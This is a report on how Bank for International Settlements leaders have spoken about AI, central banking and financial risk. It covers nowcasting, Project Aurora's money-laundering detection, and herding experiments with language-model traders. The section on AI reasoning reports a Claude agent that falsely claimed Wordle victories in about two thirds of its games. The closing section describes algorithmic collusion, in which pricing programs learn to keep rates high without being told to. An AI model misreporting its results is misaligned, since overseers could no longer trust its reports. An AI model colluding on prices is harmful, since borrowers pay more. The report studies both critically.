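# Speeches by BIS leaders on AI, central banking and financial risk

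## What the BIS is and who speaks for it on AI

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) is a financial institution in Basel, Switzerland, owned entirely by 63 central banks, the public bodies that issue money and set short-term interest rates. Founded in 1930, it serves its owners as a forum, a research body and a bank. Its members include the US Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank, the People's Bank of China and the Reserve Bank of India. The BIS estimates that its members' countries account for about 95% of world GDP.

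Since 2024, senior BIS officials have spoken often about artificial intelligence (AI), both as a tool for central banks and as a potential threat to economic and financial stability. The main speakers are Agustín Carstens, Pablo Hernández de Cos, Hyun Song Shin, Cecilia Skingsley and Tao Zhang. The weight of their statements depends on what the BIS can do and on the capacity in which each spoke.

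### What the BIS can and cannot do

Member central banks own the BIS and vote at its general meetings, so a BIS official who speaks to central bank governors is addressing the institution's owners. A Board of Directors sets strategy and supervises the management. Fabio Panetta, the governor of the Bank of Italy, has chaired the Board since 3 June 2026 (BIS, 2026). The General Manager runs the institution, which has about 600 staff.

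Much of the BIS's work consists of bringing central bankers and other officials together. Governors meet every two months, usually in Basel. The Global Economy Meeting includes the governors of 30 central banks, whose economies produce about four fifths of world GDP, and another 22 governors attend as observers. The BIS also hosts six committees. The best known, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, writes global standards for banks, but those standards are not law. According to the BIS's page *The Basel Process*, agreements reached in Basel become binding only when countries adopt them through their own legislative and regulatory procedures.

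The Monetary and Economic Department does the research and prepares the meetings. Its work goes into the Annual Economic Report, the BIS's main yearly publication. The June 2024 edition included a chapter on AI, *Artificial intelligence and the economy*.

The BIS Innovation Hub builds prototypes of financial technology with central banks. It has seven centres, from Toronto to Singapore, and Skingsley (2024), in *Change happens*, said it had almost 100 people and had produced more than 30 projects. She said explicitly that projects are not binding and that national authorities decide whether anything like a prototype goes into use. The current strategy, set out in the BIS's *Overview*, makes AI a priority for these projects, alongside cyber resilience and tokenisation (recording money or assets as digital tokens on a programmable ledger).

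The BIS has no authority over AI companies. It cannot license a model, inspect a data centre or fine a developer. It does not supervise banks either; national authorities do. When Zhang (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and central banks*, listed the ways the BIS helps central banks with AI, he named a forum for discussion, a platform for cooperation and a place to experiment, but not enforcement.

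A speech by a BIS official can influence the use of AI only by persuading its listeners. If the speech warns that banks depend on a few AI suppliers, a supervisor who finds the warning convincing can ask the banks in its country which suppliers they use and what would happen if one failed. The banks can then press their suppliers for better terms or use more of them. The speech therefore affects AI companies only indirectly, through supervisors and then banks. Advice about a central bank's own use of AI can affect them more directly, because the central bank buys from them itself.

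The General Manager also belongs to the Group of Central Bank Governors and Heads of Supervision, which decides on global banking rules and oversees the Basel Committee, according to the BIS's page *Pablo Hernández de Cos*. An argument he makes in public can later appear on that group's agenda.

### The five speakers

Carstens was General Manager from 1 December 2017 to 30 June 2025. Before that, according to the BIS's page *Agustín Carstens*, he was deputy managing director of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), finance minister of Mexico, and then governor of the Bank of Mexico. He has since moved closer to the industry. He advises the Global Finance & Technology Network (GFTN), whose *Point Zero Forum 2026 Welcome Address by Agustín Carstens, International Advisory Board* (2026) lists him as a board member of the Swiss bank UBS and a member of an institute of the payments company Visa.

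Hernández de Cos took over on 1 July 2025. He had been governor of the Bank of Spain from 2018 to 2024 and chair of the Basel Committee from 2019 to 2024. In April 2024, while he still chaired the committee, he told an audience in Washington that unchecked AI models could amplify future banking crises, according to The Star's *Banks told to anticipate risks from using AI, machine learning* (2024).

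Shin, the academic of the group, came from Princeton University in May 2014 to become Economic Adviser and head of the Monetary and Economic Department. He also ran the Innovation Hub for a time when it launched in 2019. On 16 March 2026 the BIS announced, in *Hélène Rey appointed as Economic Adviser* (2026), that he would retire at the end of August and that Rey, an economist at London Business School, would succeed him on 1 September for five years. Six days later he was nominated as governor of the Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank, and stepped back from his BIS duties at once. In its *Statement on the nomination of Hyun Song Shin as Governor* (2026), the BIS named Frank Smets acting head of the department until 1 September. Shin became governor in April.

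Skingsley, previously first deputy governor of Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, became head of the Innovation Hub on 14 September 2022. Central Banking's *People* reported that her term would last five years, but she served less than three because the Swedish government appointed her County Governor of Stockholm from 15 June 2025 (BIS, *Statement on the appointment of Cecilia Skingsley as County Governor of Stockholm*, 2025). Andréa Maechler, the Deputy General Manager, led the Hub in the interim. The BIS (2025) appointed Tommaso Mancini-Griffoli, a payments specialist at the IMF, to succeed Skingsley from 1 March 2026.

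Zhang has been Chief Representative for Asia and the Pacific, with an office in Hong Kong, since September 2022. He joined the BIS on 14 June of that year to work alongside his predecessor, who left in August (BIS, 2022), so accounts that date his arrival to June are also correct. He was previously a deputy governor of the People's Bank of China and a deputy managing director of the IMF.

Three of the five gave up their BIS duties between June 2025 and March 2026. Because the speakers changed, it is hard to tell whether any change in the message on AI over those years reflects a new view at the BIS or a new speaker's different interests.

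### How to read the speeches

Speeches at the annual general meeting in Basel come closest to an institutional position. Shin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the economy*, presented that year's special chapter on AI there, and his text has no disclaimer that the views are his own. Hernández de Cos (2026), in *Strengthening foundations for the future*, introduced two chapters of the 2026 report, which he called the "flagship publication" in which the BIS sets out its perspectives.

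Skingsley and Zhang spoke with less institutional backing. Both of their texts end with a statement that the views are the speaker's own and not necessarily those of the BIS or its member institutions. The BIS labels Zhang's remarks a "BIS management speech", as it does the General Manager's speeches, so the disclaimer is a better guide than the label to whose views a speech represents. Zhang still bases several of his points on the AI chapter in the BIS's 2024 Annual Economic Report, so the disclaimer does not signal disagreement with the institution.

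*Artificial intelligence, growth and financial stability* (Hernández de Cos, 2026), a speech the General Manager gave at a technology conference in Mumbai in September 2026, falls in between. It did not present a report and carried no disclaimer. He drew heavily on recent BIS research, and his office gives the argument weight, but he chose what to include and emphasise.

Carstens's remarks call for more caution because both sets come from secondhand accounts. Sergio Ángeles reported in Spanish, for the Mexican outlet Plaza de Armas, what Carstens told European banking authorities in Frankfurt in April 2025, when Carstens was still General Manager. GFTN published the summary of what Carstens said in Zurich in 2026, when he no longer spoke for the BIS.

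The BIS website also carries speeches by national central bankers, which can be mistaken for BIS views. Nagel gave his speech on AI, *Already here, not yet everywhere* (2026), in Rome on 21 April 2026 as president of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, and the BIS published the text with a note to that effect. On the same day Shin gave his *Inaugural address* (2026) in Seoul, and the BIS filed it in the same category. A text by Shin on the site may therefore present BIS research, if it dates from 2024, or the Bank of Korea's views, if it dates from after his appointment.

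The main speeches and remarks are these:

| Date | Speaker | Place | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Hernández de Cos, as Basel Committee chair (reported by The Star) | Washington | Risks of AI in banking |
| 30 June 2024 | Shin | Basel, annual general meeting | AI as a tool for central banks and its effects on the economy |
| 23 October 2024 | Skingsley | Philadelphia | Why central banks follow technological change |
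| April 2025 | Carstens (reported by Ángeles) | Frankfurt | Bank supervision as finance becomes digital |
| 8 October 2025 | Zhang | Mumbai | Uses of AI in central banks; monetary and financial risks |
| 2026 | Carstens, after leaving the BIS (summary by GFTN) | Zurich | AI and digital money |
| 28 June 2026 | Hernández de Cos | Basel, annual general meeting | The world economy, including the AI investment boom |
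| 10 September 2026 | Hernández de Cos | Mumbai | AI, growth and financial stability |

### The economic terms

The speakers were talking to economists and bankers, and they left a handful of terms unexplained.

*Financial stability* is the ability of the financial system to keep working under stress. A stock market can fall by a fifth without endangering it, as long as payments go through, depositors can withdraw their money and sound firms can still borrow. Central banks pursue financial stability alongside price stability, which means low and steady inflation.

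*Procyclicality* is the tendency of finance to amplify both upswings and downturns. When house prices rise, borrowers have more collateral, so banks lend more freely, and the new loans push prices up further. In a downturn the process reverses, and credit becomes scarce when households and firms need it most.

*Herding* means that many institutions make the same trade or decision at the same time. Institutions can herd without communicating if they watch the same signals and respond to them in the same way, and those that use similar AI models may do this.

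A *fire sale* is forced selling that pushes prices down and so forces others to sell. Suppose a fund holds bonds worth 100, bought with 10 of its own money and 90 of borrowed money, and its lenders let it hold at most ten times its own money. If the price of the bonds falls by 5%, the holdings are worth 95 and the fund's own money shrinks to 5. It can then hold only 50, so it has to sell 45, nearly half of its bonds. One fund can do that without moving the price much, but if herding has led a hundred funds to buy the same bonds, their sales push the price down again and force another round of selling.

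*Nowcasting* means estimating the current state of the economy before official figures appear. Statisticians publish a quarter's GDP weeks after the quarter ends, so a central bank setting interest rates in the meantime has to use data that arrive sooner, such as card payments, job advertisements or satellite images. Both Shin and Zhang count nowcasting among the important uses of AI in central banks.

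The *natural rate of interest*, or r-star, is the inflation-adjusted interest rate at which the economy runs at capacity with stable inflation. If a central bank sets its rate at 4% and people expect 2% inflation, the inflation-adjusted rate is about 2%. That rate slows the economy if r-star is 1% and stimulates it if r-star is 3%. Economists cannot observe r-star directly, and their estimates have a wide margin of error. Hernández de Cos warned in Mumbai that structural change from AI can widen that margin.

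## Hyun Song Shin in 2024: AI as a tool that depends on data

Shin spent about a third of his short speech to the BIS's annual general meeting on 30 June 2024 explaining how language models work. The rest of his argument depends on this opening explanation. If AI succeeds in finance because of data rather than some special insight, a central bank that buys a good model but has poor data gains very little.

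### From words to numbers

A computer cannot do arithmetic on a word, so a language model first turns each word into an array of numbers, called an *embedding*. The numbers work like coordinates: they place the word at a point in space, close to words with similar meanings. In Shin's example, "turtle" lies near "hawk" and "alligator" and far from words for sports or the weather. Directions in this space carry meaning too. The chapter that Shin was presenting gives the example that the step from "big" to "biggest" is very similar to the step from "small" to "smallest". If v(w) stands for the embedding of the word w, then

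v(biggest) − v(big) ≈ v(smallest) − v(small).

Early methods gave each word a single position, which fails for a word with several meanings, like "bond". Transformers, the design behind today's language models, also use the surrounding words. They place "bond" near "treasury" and "yield" in a text about government debt, near "family" in a text about relationships, and near "spy" and "martini" in a film review.

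Shin also stressed how versatile these models are. AlphaGo, the system that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could only play Go. A large language model can attempt a task it was not specifically trained to do, given an instruction in ordinary language ("zero-shot" learning) or a few examples ("few-shot" learning). Before such models, an institution had to gather training data and write code for each task.

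Shin then asked whether AI is so common in finance because it has a "magic ability to see things". He answered that the "secret ingredient" is large amounts of data. For example, a bank that relies on standard credit scores turns away some people who would have repaid. A model that also uses their rent, phone bills and bank transactions can identify these people, whom economists call "invisible primes". Without those extra records, even a very good model would lack the information to identify them.

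### Predicting the next number

Language models learn by guessing the next word in a large body of text. Shin pointed out that any input is just an array of numbers to the model, so it can process a statistical series as it would a sentence. For example, inflation over five months might be 2.1, 2.3, 2.6, 2.8 and 2.9%. Software converts these figures into tokens, the small units of text that a model reads. The model has learned from many other sequences what tends to come next, so it can give each possible next figure a probability. It might rate 3.0% as the most likely and 5.0% as very unlikely. The result is a forecast, or a nowcast if the month is already over.

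With older nowcasting methods, economists have to specify and train a model for each task. They could use a language model without that step. It can also sort company reports or social media posts by topic, such as consumer demand or credit conditions, and score whether the tone is improving. One application uses the Beige Book, a collection of reports from the US Federal Reserve's business contacts. An algorithm finds the sentences about supply chains, scores their tone and produces an index of bottlenecks, which economists can use to predict inflationary pressure.

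Shin warned central banks against "magical thinking", the belief that AI tools alone will bring miraculous results. He said AI is good at finding a needle in a haystack, but someone has to supply a haystack with a needle in it.

The comparison between words and statistics is weaker than Shin suggested. The internet holds an enormous amount of text, but a country that has published quarterly GDP since 1950 has only about 300 observations, many of them from an economy very unlike today's. A model can also learn from other countries' data, but whether this makes its nowcasts more accurate needs testing, and Shin offered no forecasting record in the speech. The chapter acknowledges that financial crises are too rare, and too different from one another, for models that need a lot of data to be relied on alone.

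Shin had sounded more enthusiastic five days earlier. In the BIS's *Central banks must prepare for AI's profound impact on economy* (2024), a press release about the chapter, he said that faster and richer information could help central banks "predict and steer the economy better".

### Project Aurora

Shin saw even more potential in payments than in nowcasting. Money launderers move funds through chains of accounts at different banks, often in different countries, so no single bank sees the whole chain. His main evidence that AI can help detect this was Project Aurora, an experiment by the BIS Innovation Hub.

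The project's report, the BIS's *Project Aurora* (2023), describes a simulation of two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses, using 29 financial institutions in six countries. The team then added two kinds of money laundering to the data. In *complex layering*, money leaves one account, spreads through layers with more and more accounts, and comes together again at the end. Intermediaries take a small cut at each step. In *smurfing*, launderers split a large sum into amounts small enough to stay below a reporting threshold.

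The team compared four machine learning models with a rule-based system, which flags payments that meet fixed criteria such as size or frequency. A graph neural network performed best. It treats accounts as points and payments as lines between them, and learns from the shape of the network. The team ran each method on payments data from one institution, one country and all six countries.

The graph neural network found 58% of the launderers with one institution's data, 66% with national data and 79% with cross-border data. The rule-based system found 17–24% across the same three levels of data. Machine learning also reduced false alarms, which make up an estimated 90–95% of the alerts that banks' systems generate today. Most of the models trained on labelled examples cut false alarms by about 40% with one institution's data and by about 75% with national data, compared with rules applied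 to a single institution's data.

Shin labels the cross-border result in his graph "privacy-preserving cooperation", but the 79% matches the BIS's result for a test without privacy protection. In a separate test, the team encrypted account identities and added random noise to the transaction data, and the best cross-border arrangement found about 75% of launderers. The figure was about 70% with *federated learning*, in which countries kept their data at home and shared only updates to a common model. Privacy protection reduced accuracy somewhat, but not enough to invalidate Shin's point. The team had first tried to encrypt all the data in a form that still allowed calculations, but gave up because the encrypted data set was too large to process.

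Because the team had planted every crime in the simulated data, it knew exactly how many launderers each method missed. With real payments nobody knows this number, because some launderers are never detected. Simulation also let the team test every method on the same payments without exposing anyone's account.

The simulation cannot show how many launderers the same models would catch in practice. Its records had no gaps and used the same format everywhere, and no scheme lasted longer than 14 days. The team also assumed that laundering patterns stay stable over time, but criminals change their methods when banks detect them. The BIS also chose complex schemes that it called "ideal for demonstrating the objectives of the project". Pooled data should be best at revealing schemes that spread across banks and borders, so part of its advantage came from the choice of schemes.

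The BIS called for pilots with real payments. Its project page, *Project Aurora*, listed a series of real-world trials among the aims of a second phase in July 2025. A poster for that phase, *Project Aurora Phase 2*, repeats the simulated results and adds that "more work is needed".

Synthetic data are unlikely to help with financial crises, according to a footnote in the chapter, because generating them usually requires knowing the process that produces the real data. With money laundering, investigators know what many schemes look like and can imitate them.

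### Higher incomes tomorrow, higher prices today?

Shin also discussed how AI might affect inflation, using results from a model by BIS economists. In the model, AI raises supply by letting workers produce more, and raises demand by leading firms to invest and households to spend. Output grows either way, but the effect on inflation depends on whether supply or demand rises first.

If households expect AI to make them richer, they spend more before the extra capacity exists, and prices rise. If they do not expect these gains, supply grows faster than demand and inflation falls for a time. Shin left open which would happen. According to the chapter, inflation is more likely to fall, because earlier technologies of similar breadth lowered it at first. Higher wages and investment could push inflation up again later. The fall would last longer if displaced workers lacked the skills for the new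 jobs, since people without work spend less.

The model compares two extremes, one in which nobody anticipates the gains and one in which everybody anticipates them perfectly. Real households fall between the two, and their expectations differ. In a US survey by BIS economists and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, men and people with more education or higher incomes expected to benefit more from AI than others did. The practical danger for a central bank is mistaking a temporary fall in inflation for a lasting one.

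AI can also change how quickly prices move. Large online retailers already use algorithms that adjust prices often and keep them uniform across regions. If smaller firms do the same, changes in fuel costs or the exchange rate could affect consumer prices sooner.

### Can a language model reason?

Six months before the speech, Perez-Cruz and Shin (2024) tested whether a language model could be trusted with economic reasoning. In *Testing the cognitive limits of large language models*, they gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, a well-known logic puzzle.

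Cheryl names ten possible dates for her birthday: 15, 16 or 19 May; 17 or 18 June; 14 or 16 July; and 14, 15 or 17 August. She tells Albert only the month and Bernard only the day. Albert says that he does not know the birthday, but is sure that Bernard does not know it either. The days 18 and 19 each appear only once, so Bernard would know the birthday if he had been told either of them. Albert can rule this out only if his month is neither May nor June. Bernard then says that he now knows the date, so his day cannot be 14, which appears in both remaining months. Albert replies that he knows too. August still has two possible dates, so the birthday must be 16 July.

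GPT-4 solved the original puzzle in all three attempts. Perez-Cruz and Shin then changed the names and months but kept the logic the same. The model gave two wrong answers and one right answer that lacked sound reasoning. Both wrong answers mentioned May and June, which were no longer in the puzzle. Perez-Cruz and Shin concluded that the model had seemed to master the puzzle because the wording was familiar, and they urged caution wherever economic analysis needs rigorous reasoning.

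The test was small, with one model and three attempts at each version. In an online annex, Perez-Cruz and Shin explained that they had not asked GPT-4 to work step by step, because they wanted to know whether it could produce a reliable argument without such help. The chapter repeated the finding and made the broader claim that AI could not yet perform tasks that require logical reasoning and judgment.

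That verdict is now out of date on logical reasoning. Perez-Cruz and Shin (2025), in *Putting AI agents through their paces on general tasks*, noted that the best models still scored in single digits on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. They correctly predicted that AI would master such tests sooner than most people expected. QbitAI (September 2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the benchmark's Tier 4, where the best score had been about 5% in July 2025. AI now also settles open research questions. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof of half of a Millennium Prize problem, on the quantum theory behind the strong nuclear force, according to Dan Kagan-Kans (November 2026) in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*.

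By 2025, however, Perez-Cruz and Shin had moved on to a different objection. They asked an AI agent, a version of Anthropic's Claude that could operate a computer, to play the word game Wordle on 63 days. It won 17 times, and in two thirds of the games it falsely announced a victory. They argued that an agent that does not notice its own failure is a poor candidate for monetary policy, where officials have to recognise that their forecasts have gone wrong and change course, as when inflation rose rapidly in 2021. They judged AI agents to be "some way off" from displacing human decision-makers.

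The BIS's view that AI should not set interest rates rests on this kind of argument. The chapter argues more generally that AI is no substitute for human judgment and needs supervision by experts who understand the economy. The Wordle scores come from agents that are now almost two years old, so they are weak evidence about current ones. A better reason for caution is that nothing can check an interest rate decision on the day it is made as reliably as a computer can check a mathematical proof. NDTV's *World's central banks are wary of AI, struggling to quit the dollar* reports that one participant in a survey of ten central banks took a similar view, saying that AI helps them see more, "but decisions must remain with people".

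### The call for a community of practice

If data matter most, central banks have a problem, because they no longer hold much of the data they need. Statistical agencies and central banks used to collect most economic data and provide them to everyone else, but private firms now own much of the text, images and transaction records that AI can use. Commercial vendors have also raised their prices markedly and tightened their conditions of use.

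Central banks face a similar difficulty with models. Buying one is cheaper at first, but the central bank then understands less about how the model works and depends on a few suppliers. Building one requires expensive computing and staff who understand both economics and programming, and public institutions often cannot match private-sector pay.

Shin proposed a "community of practice" in which central banks share knowledge, data, methods and AI tools. One central bank could adapt a model to central banking and let the others use it. Several could buy commercial data or train staff together. They could also agree on *metadata*, the information that describes a data set, such as its source, units and frequency. Metadata matters more when software gathers the data, because a program that finds the number 3.2 needs it to identify the number as a growth rate or an interest rate. Skingsley and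 Zhang later repeated the call for cooperation.

Central banks will share sensitive information when clear rules govern its use, and there are precedents for this. National authorities have supplied the BIS with international banking statistics since the 1970s, and the International Data Hub collects confidential data on large global banks.

Shin said little in the speech about the obstacles to going further, and he treated confidentiality mainly as a technical problem that privacy-preserving methods can solve. The Aurora report is more cautious. Encrypted personal data may still not count as anonymous, because someone with the key can recover the identities, and some countries require data to stay within their borders. The report also leaves open who would pay for a shared system and who would be liable for mistakes. Central banks cannot settle all of these issues among themselves because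 some require legislation.

Private ownership of data also limits the plan. If a vendor's licence forbids a central bank to pass data on, the bank cannot share it even with other members of its community. Joint purchases could help, but only if the vendor agrees to them.

Unequal resources also make sharing difficult. According to the chapter, small central banks would gain most from sharing, which is plausible because they can least afford to build their own models. But they still need people who can run a shared model and notice when it does not fit their economy. Harish Natarajan of the World Bank said authorities in emerging economies often lack the data and skills to embed AI in their work, according to Devdiscourse's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns*.

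Central banks have become more interested in AI since 2024. Araujo, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Governance and implementation of artificial intelligence in central banks*, reported on a 2024 survey by the Irving Fisher Committee, a forum of central bank statisticians and economists with 110 members. Members were actively experimenting with generative AI, but many were still at an early stage of adoption. In Central Banking's *Economics Benchmarks 2026 report* (2026), economics departments rated AI's impact on their work at three out of five on average, nearly 50% higher than in 2023 and 2024. Cova (2026), in *AI readiness in central banks*, published by the BIS in October, linked the interest to AI's potential to support a wide range of central bank activities.

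The sharing that has followed the speech, as distinct from interest and adoption, consists largely of methods and experience. The BIS's *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025), a report to the G20 group of large economies, describes how authorities use AI. The Irving Fisher Committee's *Data science in central banking* (2026) covers central banks' work with generative AI.

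In November 2026 Perez-Cruz, Shin's co-author on the puzzle test, published a tool of the kind the speech had called for. The framework, introduced in *MaRCo@BIS* (Perez-Cruz, 2026), lets an ordinary AI coding agent carry out econometric analysis for central bankers. It consists of plain-text workflow files, a verified dictionary of standard model specifications and a tested reference library. Central banks can share such material far more easily than payment records because it need not contain confidential data.

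## Carstens, Skingsley and Zhang: similar models and few suppliers

Shin wanted central banks to share data and models. Many commercial banks and investment funds already share models in a sense, because they buy them from the same few suppliers. Carstens, Skingsley and Zhang all saw a danger in this. None of them tested the idea, so the case for it depends on their reasoning and on research by others.

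### What the three speakers said

*Strong together* (Carstens, 2024), a dinner speech to European banking supervisors, is mostly a defence of Basel III, the international rules on bank capital and liquidity. Carstens gave it in Frankfurt on 3 September 2024, although Ángeles's account in Spanish is dated April 2025. Near the end, he said that digital finance may amplify familiar risks, because depositors can withdraw their money faster and automated models may worsen procyclicality. He also listed risks outside bank supervisors' traditional work, including digital fraud, the ethics of AI models, the use of personal data and reliance on critical outside suppliers. He said supervisors would therefore have to work with competition, privacy and security authorities, and would also need staff who can build and check models. Such staff are scarce, and he suggested that industry levies might help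 pay for them.

Carstens returned to the subject in Zurich in 2026, after leaving the BIS and taking up his posts at UBS and Visa's institute. According to GFTN's summary, he was now more worried about how alike institutions had become than about AI inside any one of them. Dozens of systemically important institutions, whose failure could damage the whole financial system, run AI with the same data, vendors and logic, so one signal could set off the same response everywhere before any person had judged it. He added that nobody knows whether the institution, the vendor or whoever assembled the training data is responsible for a harmful decision. UBS is a systemically important bank, so his own company has a stake in the answer.

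Skingsley spoke in Mauritius the day after Carstens's Frankfurt dinner. In *The transformative power of innovation in the financial system* (Skingsley, 2024), she named reliance on a small number of algorithm providers as a risk to financial stability. She mentioned this in one sentence, alongside cyber risks and concerns about bias and fairness. At the end she said that AI and tokenisation belong "in the public square rather than in walled gardens", where they would benefit only a few. She did not explain how central banks could achieve this when private companies build the leading models.

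In Philadelphia seven weeks later, Skingsley barely mentioned AI, but her examples from history help explain how a technology ends up with few suppliers. England had about 125 miles of railway in 1830 and 13,000 miles forty years later. That expansion came with a financial bubble, terrible accidents and a very inefficient network, which improved once the companies agreed on a common gauge. In the 1960s and 1970s, stockbrokers raced to replace paper with computers. The winners bought out rivals that could not run their computers as well, and dominated securities markets for decades. Skingsley's own point was that technological change is messy and that central banks have to understand it, partly because they run payment systems themselves. The common gauge also shows that sameness has benefits, since it let trains run across the whole network.

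Zhang gave a fuller account of the risks in a speech in Mumbai in October 2025. If many institutions use similar algorithms for credit risk, trading or managing portfolios, he said, they may all respond to stress in the same way and set off large sales. AI models might also lead many of them to hoard cash at once. He also listed dependence on a few providers as a risk, which he traced to the high cost of developing and running advanced models. On monetary policy, he said AI could shift lending from banks to other financial firms, a possibility Shin had not raised. These firms respond more than banks to measures aimed at long-term interest rates, such as central banks' bond purchases.

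In *The financial stability implications of artificial intelligence and digital finance*, a speech given in Hong Kong on 26 January 2026, Zhang (2026) described three ways AI could threaten stability. Faster trading can strain liquidity, a breakdown at a shared supplier can disrupt many firms, and similar models can spread stress from one institution to another. He said these risks are not fundamentally new, but that AI may make them larger, faster and harder to see. AI services also cross borders, while responsibility for financial stability remains largely national.

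### Two risks with different remedies

The speakers often mention similar models and shared suppliers together, but they are separate risks. Similar models can lead to herding, in which institutions sell at the same time even though every model is working as its makers intended. Customers of a shared supplier all suffer if its model stops working, develops a fault or becomes more expensive. In Hong Kong, Zhang put the two risks in different categories, then combined them when he explained why shocks might grow larger. In *The rise of artificial intelligence*, an article for the European Central Bank (ECB), Leitner, Singh and colleagues (2024) had already linked concentrated suppliers to operational risk and widespread adoption to herding.

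Similar models and reliance on a few suppliers can each occur without the other. Ten funds could each build a model on their own computers, train it on the same public price history and sell on the same day. Ten banks could use one supplier's model for ten different jobs, from answering customers to writing code. They would not make the same trades, but an outage at the supplier would disrupt all ten.

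The remedies differ too. A contract with a second supplier protects a bank against an outage, but it doesn't reduce herding if both models produce the same advice. Trading halts can slow a sell-off, but they don't help a bank whose supplier has failed.

The two risks combine when a supplier sends out a faulty update. If the update makes a widely used credit model too pessimistic, many lenders will cut credit at the same time, and each may take the others' caution as a sign that its own is justified.

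### The herding argument, step by step

The argument that similar models cause herding has five premises:

1. Many institutions use AI for decisions that move markets, such as whether to buy, sell or lend.
2. Their models are alike, because they share data, vendors or methods.
3. Similar models recommend the same action when they receive the same news.
4. Institutions act on the recommendation quickly, and nobody overrules it.
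5. The combined trades are large enough to move prices, and the new prices prompt more trades.

If all five hold, a modest shock can turn into a fire sale. Adoption figures support the premise about market-moving decisions less than they appear to. According to GFTN's summary, nearly 90% of major financial institutions use AI for fraud detection, liquidity management and compliance. Fraud detection can't lead a bank to sell assets, though liquidity management can.

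Evidence that people are leaving decisions to AI is indirect. The ECB's November 2026 study, *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), used figures from the AI company Anthropic. Automation accounted for 39% of task-oriented conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai service in August 2025, up from 27% in January, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). Those figures cover users of all kinds, so they are weak evidence of how trading desks use AI.

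An example made up for this report shows how similar models can deepen a fall in prices. Ten funds each hold 100 units of a bond. Each fund has a trigger, the percentage fall in price at which it sells 20 units. Every 50 units sold cut the price by 1% of its starting level. Bad news then lowers the price by 5%.

If all ten funds have a trigger of 5%, they sell 200 units between them. That takes another 4% off the price, and the total fall reaches 9%. If the triggers are instead 5%, 6%, 7% and so on up to 14%, only one fund sells. Its 20 units take another 0.4% off the price, and the fall stops at 5.4%, before the next trigger at 6%.

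Varied triggers give less protection when the initial shock is larger:

| Fall caused by the bad news | Total fall if all triggers are 5% | Total fall if triggers run from 5% to 14% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 5.4% |
| 9% | 13% | 11.8% |
| 11% | 15% | 15% |

After an initial fall of 11%, each round of sales sets off the next until all ten funds have sold, so variety makes no difference. A shared trigger is not always worse, since none of the funds would sell after a 5% fall if they all had a trigger of 10%. With similar models, either all the funds sell or none do, which is dangerous when nobody knows where the common trigger lies. The example also leaves out buyers. Falling prices normally attract some, but fewer will buy if their models also recommend selling.

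### Do AI agents follow the crowd?

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) of the US Federal Reserve repeated a trading experiment that other economists had run with 32 financial professionals in London. They replaced the professionals with four language models. The traders deal in an asset that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. Each receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees what earlier traders did, and then decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing.

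In the basic version, the price already reflects everything that earlier trades have revealed. If those trades imply a probability q that the asset is worth 100, the price is 100q. After a good signal, a trader should value the asset at

100 × 0.7q / (0.7q + 0.3(1 − q)).

Suppose heavy buying has pushed the price to 80. The asset is then worth about 90 to a trader with a good signal and about 63 to one with a bad signal. The trader with the bad signal should therefore sell, even though everyone else has been buying.

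In the basic version, the AI agents followed their signals in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. In another version, where the price adjusts slowly and joining the crowd can be profitable, the AI agents followed their signals 97% of the time and the professionals 51%. The AI agents never herded in either version. They ignored their signal in about 9% of decisions in the basic version, but each time they went against the crowd. They may have avoided herding because, according to the models' explanations, they valued the asset from their own signal alone in nearly two thirds of decisions and disregarded earlier trades.

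Hansen and Lee concluded that AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles. Their result is good evidence that these models tend not to copy other traders, but Carstens and Zhang were not worried about copying. Hansen and Lee explicitly set aside the risk that firms use similar models, and each trader in their experiment drew a separate signal. If ten funds' models all read the same bad news, they receive the same signal, and if they follow it, all ten will sell.

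The instructions also made a difference. After Hansen and Lee told the models when herding would be profitable, the models herded in 47% of decisions in the slow-price version, and their average profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Financial firms want profits, so they will probably tune their models in this direction.

In another variation, Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad news, the reverse of the usual convention. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed well. Funds that all relied on the older model would have made the same mistakes at the same time. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

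Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether identical models act alike in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*. Their AI investors had to decide whether to withdraw from a fund that might collapse if too many others withdrew. The investors that used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error, all withdrew, even when the fund was strong enough to make withdrawal pointless. Staying invested had sometimes paid nothing during training, while withdrawing always paid a little, so these programs learned to avoid staying.

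The language models never withdrew from a strong fund. When the fund was of middling strength, it made sense for each model to do what the others did. In that case, identical models with identical instructions formed different beliefs about what the others would do, and acted differently. This counts against the premise that similar models always recommend the same action. But when each model received its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund, their beliefs converged and they all took the same action. Real investors usually have some information of this kind, so identical models may not act differently outside the simulation.

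Anand and colleagues report that trading based on machine learning already accounts for 60–70% of US share trading volume, and methods that learn by trial and error are common in it. The case for AI herding is therefore stronger for these trading programs than for language models that give advice. But Q-learning is much simpler than a real trading system, and neither experiment can show how large a sell-off would be.

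### Algorithmic collusion

Zhang also warned of *algorithmic collusion*, in which pricing or trading programs coordinate without anyone telling them to. Suppose two lenders use programs to set interest rates. Each program learns that when it cuts its rate, the other soon follows and both earn less. Both therefore keep rates high and borrowers pay more, although the lenders never spoke to each other. Hansen and Lee point to simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which trading algorithms learned to coordinate and earned more than they would have under competition.

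Zhang gave a different cause, saying that AI systems trained on similar data may recommend similar prices. Two lenders that buy the same pricing model could charge the same rate even if neither program had learned anything about the other. Using different suppliers might help in that case, but it would not stop programs that learn from each other's behaviour.

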